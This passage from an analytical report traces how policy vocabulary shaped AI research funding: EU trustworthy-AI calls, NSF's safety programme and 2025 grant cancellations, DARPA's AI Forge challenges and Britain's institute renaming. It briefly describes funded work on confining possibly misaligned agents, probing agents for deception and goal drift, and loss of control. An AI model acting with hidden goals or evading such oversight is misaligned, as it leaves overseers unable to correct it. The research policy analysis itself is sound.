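A slogan can still change research if officials write it into funding calls. But the interview raises the possibility that Europe chose "trustworthy" partly because it had fallen behind in building AI. In that case, Europe's weak industry could explain both the word and the kind of research that followed, which would make the word's own effect harder to test.

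The guidelines were also not binding. When the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts, as Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports.

### Networks and calls

The EU funds research through multi-year programmes, Horizon 2020 until 2020 and Horizon Europe from 2021 to 2027. TAILOR, a Horizon 2020 network, had "trustworthy" in its subtitle. Its *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* describes the network's purpose as building Europe's capacity to provide the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI by combining learning, optimisation and reasoning. A TAILOR handbook entry, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, uses the 2019 guidelines as its framework.

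Learning, optimisation and reasoning are long-established branches of AI, and none is specific to safety. A specialist in optimisation could have joined TAILOR without changing topic, so the network is a likely place to find relabelling.

The guidelines' influence is clearer in ELSA, a later network for secure and safe AI. According to its entry in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, two of ELSA's three research programmes are called "technical robustness and safety" and "human agency and oversight". These are also the names of the guidelines' first two requirements.

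The Commission kept using "trustworthy" in its calls, usually next to a narrower term. A 2023 topic was titled "Efficient trustworthy AI". In a 2024 call on explainable and robust AI, listed in CORDIS, the Commission asked for systems that meet the requirements of trustworthy AI and for teams with expertise on gender and racial bias. A parallel call from the same year, also in CORDIS, repeats the passage almost word for word, so a count of mentions would include the same passage twice.

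The 2026–2027 work programme includes a topic without "trustworthy" in its title. The topic is a 2026 pilot of the "Science for AI" pillar of RAISE, a new European resource for AI science. *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, from Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants, links the pilot to the 2021 call for networks like ELSA. The word "trustworthy" may be giving way to language about scientific competitiveness, but one title is weak evidence, and an analyst would need to code every AI topic in the programme to find out.

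### One call, from text to projects

A call that closed on 21 October 2021 makes a good worked example, because its projects have finished and published results. CORDIS's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI* gives the full text. Each team had to choose one of five research areas:

1. new learning methods, including ones that combine data with symbolic reasoning
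2. transparency and explainability
3. greener AI that needs less data and energy
4. edge AI, which runs near the sensors on small devices
5. complex systems in which many people and AI systems interact

The five areas would be the same if the word "trustworthy" were deleted from the text. Only the second is mainly about a safety problem. The Commission said the first aimed to advance the "intelligence" and autonomy of AI, although it also welcomed work on performance guarantees. A team could also have applied with a project on low-power sensors.

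The Commission set aside €36 million and received 38 proposals, according to Ideal-ist's page of the same title. Nine projects won, and EVENFLOW, one of them, names all nine in *Meet the TrustWorthy AI Cluster*. It gives the call as "HUMAN-01", but that is the name of a much larger call with 24 topics, which had 206 applications and 46 winners according to the Czech Technical University in Prague (2022). The records of individual projects confirm that the nine belong to the call's first topic. The success rate for that topic was 24% (nine of 38), not the 4% that comes from dividing nine by 206.

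The project budgets are consistent with this. ULTIMATE had a budget of €3.53 million (Łukasiewicz-PIAP, *ULTIMATE Project*), REXASI-PRO €3.55 million (DevelopmentAid, *REliable & eXplAinable Swarm Intelligence for People with Reduced mObility*, 2022), TUPLES €3.80 million (Pozzi, 2024), AutoFair €3.84 million (according to the Czech university), and ENEXA €3.99 million (ENEXA, *Efficient Explainable Learning on Knowledge Graphs*). The average is €3.74 million, and nine projects of that size would cost about €34 million.

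The table gives the problem codes for each project.

| Project | What the team set out to do | Main code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFair | Certify and explain fairness in hiring, advertising and banking | Content safety and fairness | Interpretability |
| ENEXA | Learn from large knowledge graphs in ways people can follow | Interpretability | None |
| EVENFLOW | Forecast critical events in medicine, factories and infrastructure | Unfamiliar conditions and verification | Interpretability |
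| REXASI-PRO | Certify self-driving wheelchairs and the drones that work with them | Unfamiliar conditions and verification | Interpretability |
| SAFEXPLAIN | Fit machine learning into safety-critical cars, trains and spacecraft | Unfamiliar conditions and verification | Monitoring, oversight and correction |
| SustainML | Cut the energy that machine learning uses | None | None |
| TALON | Divide AI work between local devices and the cloud | None | None |
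| TUPLES | Verify and explain automatic planning and scheduling | Unfamiliar conditions and verification | Interpretability |
| ULTIMATE | Validate and explain AI for warehouse robots and satellites | Unfamiliar conditions and verification | Interpretability |

Five of the nine are mainly about verification, and six have interpretability as a main or second code. No team worked on specifying goals or on dangerous capabilities.

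Several of these codes required some judgement. The failure AutoFair addresses is biased treatment of job applicants and bank customers, but a keyword search could have put the project under alignment or control. Its full title, *Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence with Guarantees*, sounds like alignment research and resembles the title of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the problem of control. The team also promises "approaches inspired by control theory" in its CORDIS project description, *Exploring the ethical use of AI*.

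EVENFLOW is the weakest of the verification cases. The summary in CORDIS's *Improving AI to forecast complex events* is mostly about better forecasting. The team proposed formal verification because neural predictors are brittle, and a strict coder might count verification as a tool rather than the project's purpose.

How a coder classifies ENEXA depends on which text they read. The proposal, CORDIS's *Improved knowledge graphs key to working with artificial intelligence data more efficiently*, describes people and machines working out an explanation together through conversation. The team's later report, CORDIS's *Efficient Explainable Learning on Knowledge Graphs*, lists five core innovations. The first is a graph database up to 1,000 times faster than its rivals, and only the last is mainly about explaining results. The project won funding as explainable AI, but much of what it delivered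 was database engineering. Unlike a count of awards, coding the proposal and the results separately would show this shift.

By contrast, SAFEXPLAIN's first report, *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* (CORDIS), has little on explaining models, despite the project's name, and a great deal on when to trust them. One of the project's tools detects inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained only to recognise people. Such an input makes φ, the assumption in the earlier formula, false.

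The two projects without codes may be the most interesting for testing the word's effect. CORDIS's *Application Aware, Life-Cycle Oriented Model-Hardware Co-Design Framework* reports SustainML's work on efficient chips and on training with less data. None of the eight codes fits, but "environmental well-being" is part of the sixth requirement, so the project matches the European meaning of trustworthy. TALON is harder to defend, because CORDIS's *Innovative AI architecture for next-generation industry* describes cloud orchestration, a lightweight blockchain and digital twins (virtual copies of machines), and mentions trustworthiness mainly as a benefit of these. If both projects received the average grant, about €7.5 million of the money for trustworthy AI went to work outside the eight codes.

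AutoFair's publications also suggest that the call funded people who already worked on fairness, one of the Commission's requirements. The team listed 23 papers and preprints after 18 months, ten of them with fairness or bias in the title. One of the ten, on fairness in virtual power plants, came out in a journal in January 2023, three months after the project began. Peer review alone often takes longer than that, so the researchers were almost certainly studying fairness before they had the grant.

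A title search would have been a poor guide to the wider call too. "Trustworthy" appears in the titles of three of its 24 topics, worth €66 million together, but €17 million of that was for open web search. The search would also have missed €10 million for research on gender, race and other biases in AI. The bias topic drew 24 proposals, or 2.4 for every million euros available, compared with about one per million for the trustworthy AI topic. Many European researchers evidently wanted to work on fairness and had projects ready when the Commission offered funding.

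### Research demand from the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions trustworthy AI in its statement of purpose but defines its duties in narrower terms. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must ensure that the systems have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them.

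These duties match the problem codes much more closely than the word "trustworthy" does. Robustness to errors and faults falls under the codes for unfamiliar conditions and verification, and resistance to poisoned training data falls under adversarial robustness. The oversight duty calls for work on monitoring, oversight and correction, a code that only one of the nine projects touched on.

The Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness but doesn't define them. European standards bodies have to turn the word into test methods, and companies that follow the resulting standards are presumed to comply with the law. Researchers have to invent tests that work on neural networks before a committee can standardise them.

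Some scientists already use the coming EU standards to justify their projects. CORDIS's *Steps towards trustworthy machine learning* argues that EU verification standards will require machine learning in safety-critical applications to be demonstrably trustworthy. The TRUST-ML team therefore plans to measure the performance, robustness and interpretability of neural networks that help to run power grids. Researchers who already verified such networks would have had good reason to make the same argument, so the argument alone can't show that the law changed the team's plans.

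SAFEXPLAIN is better evidence of a practical connection. Its members talked to standards bodies while both sides were still working, gave them worked examples, and adjusted their own methods to the direction the standards were taking. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, six months before the trustworthy AI call closed, and encouraged applicants to support its "regulatory framework". Dating the law's effect from 2024 would therefore wrongly place these projects before it.

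France similarly turned "trustworthy AI" into an engineering programme. Confiance.ai (*confiance* means trust), which the state backed from 2021 to 2024, brought manufacturers such as Airbus, Renault and Thales together with public laboratories to develop methods and software for putting machine learning into products whose failure could injure people. Most of that work would fall under verification. Aircraft and car makers have had to certify their products for decades, so they would have faced this problem whatever term the government used.

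### Where loss of control came in

The rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents, introduced different words. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers of these models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Alignment, which was never one of the seven requirements, entered European policy when the code listed misalignment with human intent as a possible source of loss of control.

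The Commission had started to buy research in these terms two months earlier. In May 2025 it opened a €9 million tender, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots, one of which covers loss of control. For each risk, contractors run workshops with the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. They describe how harm could occur, propose thresholds, and build tests that only the Commission will see. Drafts of the code had circulated for months by then, so the order in which the tender and the final code appeared doesn't show which influenced the other.

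The main code for nearly all of this is the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which was absent from the 2021 projects. The organisations are different too. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that FAR.AI, a research organisation in California, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio (2026) lists itself, SaferAI and GovAI among the other members, and says it had earlier won a similar contract from the US government. These are specialists in advanced AI risks, some of them American, whereas the 2021 winners were mostly European universities and engineering institutes.

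When the wording changed, the problems and the funding recipients changed too. The AI Office also had a law to enforce, and it would probably have needed the same tests if the code had used another phrase for loss of control. An analyst could easily miss the change because CORDIS lists research grants, and the Commission bought this work through public procurement.

### Did "trustworthy" steer the research?

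The nine funded projects fit well with the claim that the word "trustworthy" steered Europe towards explainability, fairness and verification. But the other terms in the call's title, "verifiable robustness", "energy efficiency" and "transparency", are better predictors of which projects won funding. All three correspond to something in the 2019 guidelines, which suggests that the guidelines' requirements shaped the call, and the call shaped the choice of projects. Edge AI corresponds to none of the seven requirements, which suggests that officials also used the "trustworthy" label for industrial priorities they already had.

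The evidence lacks a baseline. Europe had strong groups in formal verification and symbolic AI long before 2019, and they might have won these grants under any heading. A fair test would code the AI projects that the Commission funded before the guidelines in the same way and compare the two sets. Until someone does this, the evidence better supports the view that the funding went to existing strengths than the view that it changed what European scientists study.

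The second claim is that using the word "trustworthy" led to underfunding of research on aligning general-purpose models. None of the nine projects studied this. However, the teams wrote their proposals in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when few governments funded such work, so this call is weak evidence of neglect. The 2025 tender, through which the Commission did spend money on general-purpose models, is stronger evidence. Its total budget was a quarter of what the Commission had set aside for the 2021 topic, and it paid for tests and risk models, not methods for giving a model the right goals.

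Horizon Europe has since funded work on these models, but under the older vocabulary. AIXPERT, a project listed in CORDIS, aims to make multimodal foundation models (large models that handle text, images and other data) and the agents built on them explainable, with trials in health care, recruitment and manufacturing. This is interpretability work on general-purpose models, which may help alignment but addresses a different problem. National grants could also be funding alignment work, as could European grants that let scientists choose their own subjects.

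The usual reply to the second claim is that Europe had few developers of such models. Researchers tend to study the systems their partners build, and in 2021 the Commission strongly encouraged applicants to team up with European companies. Those companies made satellites, trains and scheduling software. CORDIS's *Building trustworthy AI for planning and scheduling* and *Trustworthy AI for industries* describe work on waste collection, pilot assistance and warehouse robots. A company in these businesses cares more about whether the system will fail than about whether it has hidden goals.

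The reply explains much of the pattern in 2021 but less of it in later years. FAR.AI doesn't develop frontier models either, but it can still test them. Britain founded a state institute to study such models, though having Google DeepMind there was an advantage. The AI Act also covers foreign models sold in Europe, so European regulators need people who understand them.

Europe's weak AI industry may also explain its choice of the word "trustworthy", so the effects of the word and the industry are hard to separate. Comparing Europe with countries that adopted the word while they had leading AI companies, such as the United States, would help to separate them.

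## Following US policy words into federal research programmes

The United States is useful to compare with Europe, partly because it changed its policy vocabulary abruptly in 2025, so analysts can examine research programmes before and after the change. Many of the records are public, but those on cancelled grants have serious gaps.

### The trustworthy AI period

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defined the word in a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system.

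| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | Nearest problem code |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the needs of its intended use and performs without failure for a given time under given conditions | Unfamiliar conditions and verification |
| Safe | It doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment | Unfamiliar conditions and verification; monitoring, oversight and correction |
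| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks, theft and unexpected events | Adversarial robustness; security of AI systems |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its output | Interpretability, in part |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how it reached a decision and what its output means | Interpretability |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's anonymity and their control over their data | Security of AI systems, in part |
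| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers deal with harmful bias and discrimination | Content safety and fairness |

Like the European list, NIST's list leaves out specifying goals and evaluating dangerous capabilities. It also doesn't include human oversight, the first of the European requirements, as a separate characteristic. NIST mentions shutdown and human intervention only as ways of making a system safe.

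NIST attached no research money to its list. About a month after the guide came out, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, opened an AI safety programme called *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It offered $20 million over two years, in about nine awards a year of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about the risks of advanced AI, provided $5 million for NSF to pass on to the projects.

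NSF's call for its $20 million safety programme used the word "safe". The official term of the period, "trustworthy", appears in neither the call's introduction nor its programme description, so an analyst who searched for that term would have missed the programme.

NSF required applicants to define safety for their system (ψ in Russell and colleagues' formula), list the assumptions about its environment under which it would be safe (φ), and test whether it was safe under them. It refused proposals that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy, so capabilities research couldn't qualify just by being relabelled as safety research. It also refused research on securing AI systems against attackers, though NSF funds cybersecurity through other programmes.

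NSF gave a system "competently achieving unintended objectives" as one example of a failure. Most alignment researchers would recognise this as the problem they work on, although NSF didn't call it an alignment problem.

NSF later announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, presumably the first of the two rounds. Ten of them fall mainly under unfamiliar conditions and verification. For example, a team in Wisconsin planned to detect inputs unlike the training data, and a team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to keep power systems safe during rare events. The other, a Princeton project on a supervisor that watches robots and intervenes when necessary, falls under monitoring, oversight and correction.

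The Harvard project is the hardest to classify. The researchers wanted mathematical assurances that generative AI wouldn't stray from its intended behaviour, and they planned to provide these through checks and fail-safes. Verification therefore fits best, with oversight second, though a coder could reasonably put the project under specifying goals.

A keyword search of titles and summaries would have given misleading results here too. A University of Virginia project has "adversarial" in its title, although NSF had excluded research on adversaries. The project uses rare but realistic traffic scenarios to make self-driving software fail, and no attacker is involved. NSF promises less bias, alignment with human values and more public trust in its summary of a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois, but the research is about checking that the output of generative models satisfies safety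 constraints.

Verification was also the main topic of the European awards from 2021, perhaps because the European funder, like the NSF, asked for verifiable guarantees, which are easier to give for a braking system than for a chatbot. Europe's small number of frontier model developers may be a weaker explanation, because most of the NSF winners also worked on robots, vehicles and power grids, even though the United States had such developers. Open Philanthropy made its grant because of potential risks from advanced AI, but only the Harvard and UCLA projects are clearly about generative models.

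NSF has since archived the programme, but some of the work continues. One NSF award, for testing small self-driving cars, cites the partnership with Open Philanthropy and runs until July 2027. Papers from such projects will keep appearing for years after the government changed its words, so an analyst who relied on publication dates would attribute them to the wrong policy.

### The grants NSF cancelled in 2025

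NSF began cancelling grants on 18 April 2025, the day it published new priorities. According to NSF (2025), these included grants on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice, and misinformation.

NSF told researchers who asked about words to avoid, "There is not a list of words." But a New York Times story carried by The Spokesman-Review describes an internal review that February of awards containing words related to DEI. The two accounts are compatible, because NSF could have used words to find awards for review without banning those words from new proposals.

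NSF staff may also have had a ready-made list of grants to draw on. In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz published a list of 3,483 NSF grants that he said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives". Education Week (2025) found that slightly more than half of the cancelled grants were on Cruz's list, so being listed evidently raised a grant's risk of cancellation. But even if that share held for all 1,752 grants that NSF had cancelled by 21 May, about three quarters of the listed grants would not have been cancelled.

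The cancellation letters don't help explain individual decisions. In a court complaint, Democracy Forward (2025), a legal organisation, objects that NSF gave only the boilerplate reason that the grants "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities". Researchers had to guess why they had lost their grants. Casey Fiesler, whose cancelled grant funded work on AI literacy, suspected the word "misinformation" in the abstract. NSF staff may not have known more. In Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025), their union complains that the officers who managed the grants could not see the process.

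NSF cut some AI projects in this area, but nobody appears to have published a count of those on trustworthy AI or fairness. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others who were helping people detect deepfakes. The first project is the closest to fairness research, but it dealt with bias in the information rather than bias in an AI system.

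Totals by department give only a rough idea of the scale. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, from a volunteer project that tracks cancelled grants, lists 1,043 grants, of which 85 (about 8%), worth $44.6 million, were in computer science. COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* reports that the official list reached 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion by 21 May, so the number in computer science probably rose as well. The number of cancelled fairness projects could be higher than 85, because NSF's social science and education departments also fund research on AI and lost far more grants. It could also be much lower, if most of the 85 were about who gets to study computer science.

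The data for a proper count exist. TidyTuesday's *National Science Foundation Grant Terminations under the Trump Administration* (2025) provides a public dataset of more than 1,000 of the grants, with titles, abstracts and a marker for Cruz's list. An analyst would need to code the abstracts by problem, extend the work to NSF's longer list, and compare the result with all the fairness grants active on 17 April 2025. The comparison is needed because 20 cancellations would be a disaster for a field with 25 grants but a minor loss for one with 500.

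Four features of the records could distort the count:

- **Outreach.** NSF judges every proposal partly on its wider benefits, and many applicants used to meet this requirement by promising to recruit women or minorities into science. A verification project could therefore contain a DEI word that has nothing to do with its research.
- **Cuts by institution.** Nearly 200 of the cancelled grants were Harvard's, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). NSF ended these as a block, so their topics reveal nothing about its view of the topics.
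- **Reversals.** A court order made NSF restore 114 awards by 30 June 2025, most of them presumably at the University of California, whose researchers had brought the case. In a separate case that September, a judge declined to halt the other cancellations, which Lakhani (2025), in *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation*, puts at more than 1,600.
- **Missing records.** As of May 2026, NSF hadn't updated its public list for almost a year, according to Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*. In April 2026 it also suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, on a wide range of topics, over alleged failures to disclose foreign funding. Suspensions don't appear in public grant records at all.

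Some fairness research survived. An NSF award on trustworthy machine learning, which has fairness between groups as one of its three aims, was still listed in April 2026. NSF's rules also allow research on protected groups when studying those groups is intrinsic to the research question. Using the word "trustworthy" or "fairness" does not seem to have been enough to end a grant.

Misinformation is different because NSF announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if the work could be used to infringe free speech. Some of that research falls under content safety and fairness, so the policy did exclude part of that problem code. The technical problem remained acceptable in other settings. For example, three months after the cuts began, the White House's national AI strategy included a section on combating synthetic media in the legal system.

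Cancellations also don't show all the research that is excluded, because NSF now returns proposals that don't fit its priorities, sometimes after reviewers have assessed them. Ross reports that NSF was making very few new grants by May 2026. If so, a fall in new fairness grants would be weak evidence of a policy against fairness research, because researchers in every field lost opportunities.

### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

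The White House published its national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Its section "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" recommends a technology programme led by DARPA, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST renamed in June 2025. According to CSET, the reason given is that unpredictable AI systems are difficult to use in high-stakes national security work.

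DARPA followed the White House's sentence almost exactly. AI Forge has the same three subjects and the same three agencies, and DARPA quotes the sentence in a footnote. Few policy words in China or Europe have passed into a research call so directly, or in a way that is so well documented.

However, the White House didn't write the fifteen challenges. At a DARPA workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies agreed on what the programme should study. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the strategy. DARPA doesn't mention any universities at the workshop, although universities will do the research. Companies that already studied attacks on their own models would have had good reason to want more of that work, so the challenges may match the three words partly because of what the companies were already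 doing.

The meaning of "control" shifted. In the same month as the workshop, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, defined AI control as ensuring that systems remain in human control. DARPA's definition in June was broader, requiring that systems reliably execute human intent. An agent that stops whenever its operator tells it to, but has been trained towards the wrong goal, would meet the committee's definition but not DARPA's.

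DARPA says control should make it possible to specify goals, prevent unintended behaviour, correct systems quickly, and keep human oversight effective as AI improves. Specifying goals is ordinary alignment research. The table applies the usual coding rule to all fifteen challenges.

| Heading | Challenge, in general terms | Main code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions | Interpretability | None |
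| Interpretability | Explain failures that emerge over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Interpretability | Monitoring, oversight and correction |
| Interpretability | Generate reliable explanations automatically for different users | Interpretability | None |
| Interpretability | Trace an agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools | Interpretability | Monitoring, oversight and correction |
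| Interpretability | Check AI-generated science that exceeds human expertise | Unfamiliar conditions and verification | Monitoring, oversight and correction |
| Control | Build models that follow the operator's intent and ask when unsure | Specifying goals and values | Monitoring, oversight and correction |
| Control | Record where a system's components came from and what has changed | Security of AI systems | Unfamiliar conditions and verification |
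| Control | Confine agents that may not be trustworthy | Monitoring, oversight and correction | Unfamiliar conditions and verification |
| Control | Correct or pause an agent while it is running | Monitoring, oversight and correction | None |
| Control | Design tests that predict how agents behave in real use | Unfamiliar conditions and verification | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities |
| Robustness | Limit the damage from poisoned training data | Adversarial robustness | None |
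| Robustness | Defend against attackers that learn from repeated attempts | Adversarial robustness | None |
| Robustness | Keep groups of agents working when some have been subverted | Adversarial robustness | Security of AI systems |
| Robustness | Protect systems that keep learning from new data | Adversarial robustness | Unfamiliar conditions and verification |
| Robustness | Develop credible measures of resistance to attack | Adversarial robustness | None |

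"Interpretability" and "robustness" are good predictors of the research listed under them. Four of the five interpretability challenges and all five robustness challenges have the main code that their heading suggests. But the five control challenges are spread over four codes, and only two are mainly about monitoring and correcting a system. In American policy, "control" is now an umbrella term, much as "trustworthy" was, though a narrower one.

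At least three of the five control challenges involve alignment problems. The first addresses goals directly. In the challenge on confining agents, DARPA gives "internal misalignment", where an agent has learned goals its operator didn't intend, as a basic reason for distrust. The research would limit the harm from such an agent without changing its goals, so it is AI control in the narrower sense that safety researchers use. The challenge on predictive tests includes probing agents for deception and for goals that drift over time.

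Some of the codes are debatable. The record of components could go under verification, because DARPA worries mostly about accidental errors, such as flawed synthetic data. The challenge on groups of agents could go under security if the attacker has broken into an agent rather than just sent it false messages.

The challenge on AI-generated science resembles the 2026 task on "safe and trustworthy" AI in China's national major project. Neither that phrase nor "interpretability" gives much idea of what the work involves.

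### What changed between the two programmes

NSF helped to develop AI Forge, so it was involved in both the 2023 safety call and the 2026 challenges. The next table compares the two. Its last two columns count only main codes. The last column shows what DARPA asked for, because there are no AI Forge projects to classify yet.

| Problem code | NIST's list, 2023 | NSF's call, 2023 | NSF's 11 projects | AI Forge's 15 challenges |
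|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying goals and values | No | Mentioned | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | Excluded | 0 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar conditions and verification | Yes | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Interpretability | Yes | As a possible method | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring, oversight and correction | In part | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Content safety and fairness | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
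| Security of AI systems | Yes | Excluded | 0 | 1 |

Some of the research that NSF called safety continues at DARPA under the word control. In 2023 NSF complained that tests on a fixed set of examples give little assurance about unfamiliar conditions, and DARPA makes nearly the same complaint about static benchmarks in its challenge on predictive tests. A team from the NSF programme could probably adapt its proposal for DARPA if it moved from vehicles or power grids to AI agents.

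The biggest addition is adversarial robustness, which was ineligible under the NSF programme but makes up a third of DARPA's challenges. Retitling such a project would not have made it eligible for NSF funding. Interpretability also became more prominent. NSF had allowed it as a way of finding unexpected behaviour "in some instances", whereas DARPA made it one of three headings.

Causes other than the new words are also plausible. DARPA works for the military, which has to expect attackers regardless of how the White House words its policy. AI agents had also become far more common by 2026, and DARPA devotes several challenges to them. A civilian call from 2026 with the same three headings would be a better comparison, if NSF publishes one.

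Fairness disappeared from the policy list, but NSF's safety call had never included it, so AI Forge didn't take money away from fairness research. The House Science Committee reports that the White House also wants NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its risk guide, which NIST is now revising. A presidential order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Testing for ideological neutrality also falls under content safety and fairness. The government is therefore still interested in biased output, but it is concerned with a different kind of bias and is acting through purchasing rules rather than research grants.

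The White House gave the evaluation of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks to CAISI under a different part of its strategy, which helps explain AI Forge's zero for dangerous capabilities. That zero does not mean the United States has no interest in the subject.

### Whether anyone has been paid

The policy wording can be traced to projects DARPA plans to fund but not yet to any awards, as DARPA doesn't appear to have announced any by early December. It plans several projects a year, each worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. When it asked universities about their capabilities in June 2026, it received nearly 130 responses. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* showed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. In October, DARPA was still using the future tense to describe the forum that will run the projects.

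The first competition had begun, though, and it capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads but not cloud computing. NSF's largest safety projects could get the same sum, but over as long as four years, so an AI Forge team could spend about four times as much per year. AI Forge as a whole may still be smaller. DARPA hasn't published a total, but five projects at the cap would cost $7.5 million a year, against the $10 million NSF planned.

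The selection rules should make the results unusually informative. Each university can submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge under one heading. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and security must choose between them, and its choice will show which heading it thinks it can win under. A programme council then picks some proposals for a pitch day and selects the winners afterwards. If DARPA released the losing proposals, even without names, analysts could test for selection directly.

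The list of universities in AI Forge is weak evidence of whether it attracts the same researchers as NSF's safety projects. Of the 15 institutions in NSF's 11 safety projects, 12 have joined AI Forge, including Harvard, which had lost nearly 200 NSF grants the year before. But the list covers most large American research universities, so this overlap would be likely even if completely different researchers applied. An analyst would have to compare the lead scientists and their earlier papers.

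DARPA intends to revise the challenges every six months, and GovSignals expects new calls at about the same pace. Matching the first awards to what DARPA asked for will require the June 2026 list, since a later one could include problems that the winners suggested.

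## Comparing institute charters before and after a change of name

A change in a government institute's name can show the effect of a policy word more clearly than a new grant programme can. AI Forge differs from NSF's 2023 safety call in its main sponsor, date and budget as well as its wording, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A renamed institute usually keeps the same staff, subject and contracts at first, so there are fewer explanations to rule out if its research then moves to other problems. If the research stays the same, probably only the name changed.

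AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study the risks of AI and ways to reduce them. Britain and the United States announced the first two at a summit in November 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from their names. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces China's equivalent to the same summit.

### How to make the comparison

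The comparison needs the charter, research agenda, job adverts, grants and papers from the year before the name change and the year after it. These documents change at different speeds. A minister can change a charter within a day. Job adverts usually change early too, because an institute that wants to publish chemistry research has to hire chemists first. Grants take months to award, and papers take longer.

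1. Find the official text that announced the new name, and note what else changed around that date, such as the budget, the minister or the director.
2. Collect the earlier documents from a web archive, because institutes overwrite their pages and don't always keep them current. In October 2026 the description in the code of the AI Security Institute's homepage still placed it in a department that the British government had broken up in July.
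3. Assign problem codes in the usual way, with the institute's name removed as well as the policy words.
4. Sort the problems into those that ended, continued and began. A problem ended only if the earlier documents show real work on it, and began only if they show none.
5. Weight the results by staff and money, since a charter can list a subject that nobody at the institute works on.
6. Repeat the exercise for an institute that kept its name. Canada, for example, still had an AI Safety Institute in July 2025. If both institutes moved towards the same problems, the new name is unlikely to be the cause.

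### Britain: from safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The announcement doesn't mention disinformation, so it isn't evidence that the institute gave up that subject.

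Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". This and his earlier statement can both be true only if the institute had done little on bias before the name change. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. Both men had reasons to reassure the institute's staff and the companies whose models it tested, so its documents are better evidence than what either man said.

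Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees science policy. He left bias to other schemes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination by AI systems. Someone who read only the press release, or looked only at the institute, would record fairness as excluded, though the department said it was still funding work on it elsewhere.

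The press release also presented a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a military research body, as a future plan, but the letter described the institute and the laboratory as already working together closely. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence. That may be right about the government's intentions, but an analyst should probably list the partnership as continuing rather than new.

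The table gives the main changes at the institute.

| | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| Ended | Any focus on bias |
| Continued | Tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons |
| Began | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office (February 2025), a Challenge Fund for outside researchers (March 2025) and a fund for alignment research (July 2025) |
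| Budget | £50 million a year under the old name, £66 million a year by June 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time staff under the old name, more than 100 technical staff by June 2026 |

The earlier budget and staff figures come from Singer and colleagues, and the later ones from the AI Security Institute. The budget rose by about a third. The staff figures aren't comparable, because the earlier one includes all full-time staff and the later one excludes policy and operations staff.

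The dates of the new funds also matter. techUK (2025), a trade association, puts the launch of the Challenge Fund in March, a month after the renaming. Officials rarely design a research fund in a month, so most of the planning probably took place under the old name.

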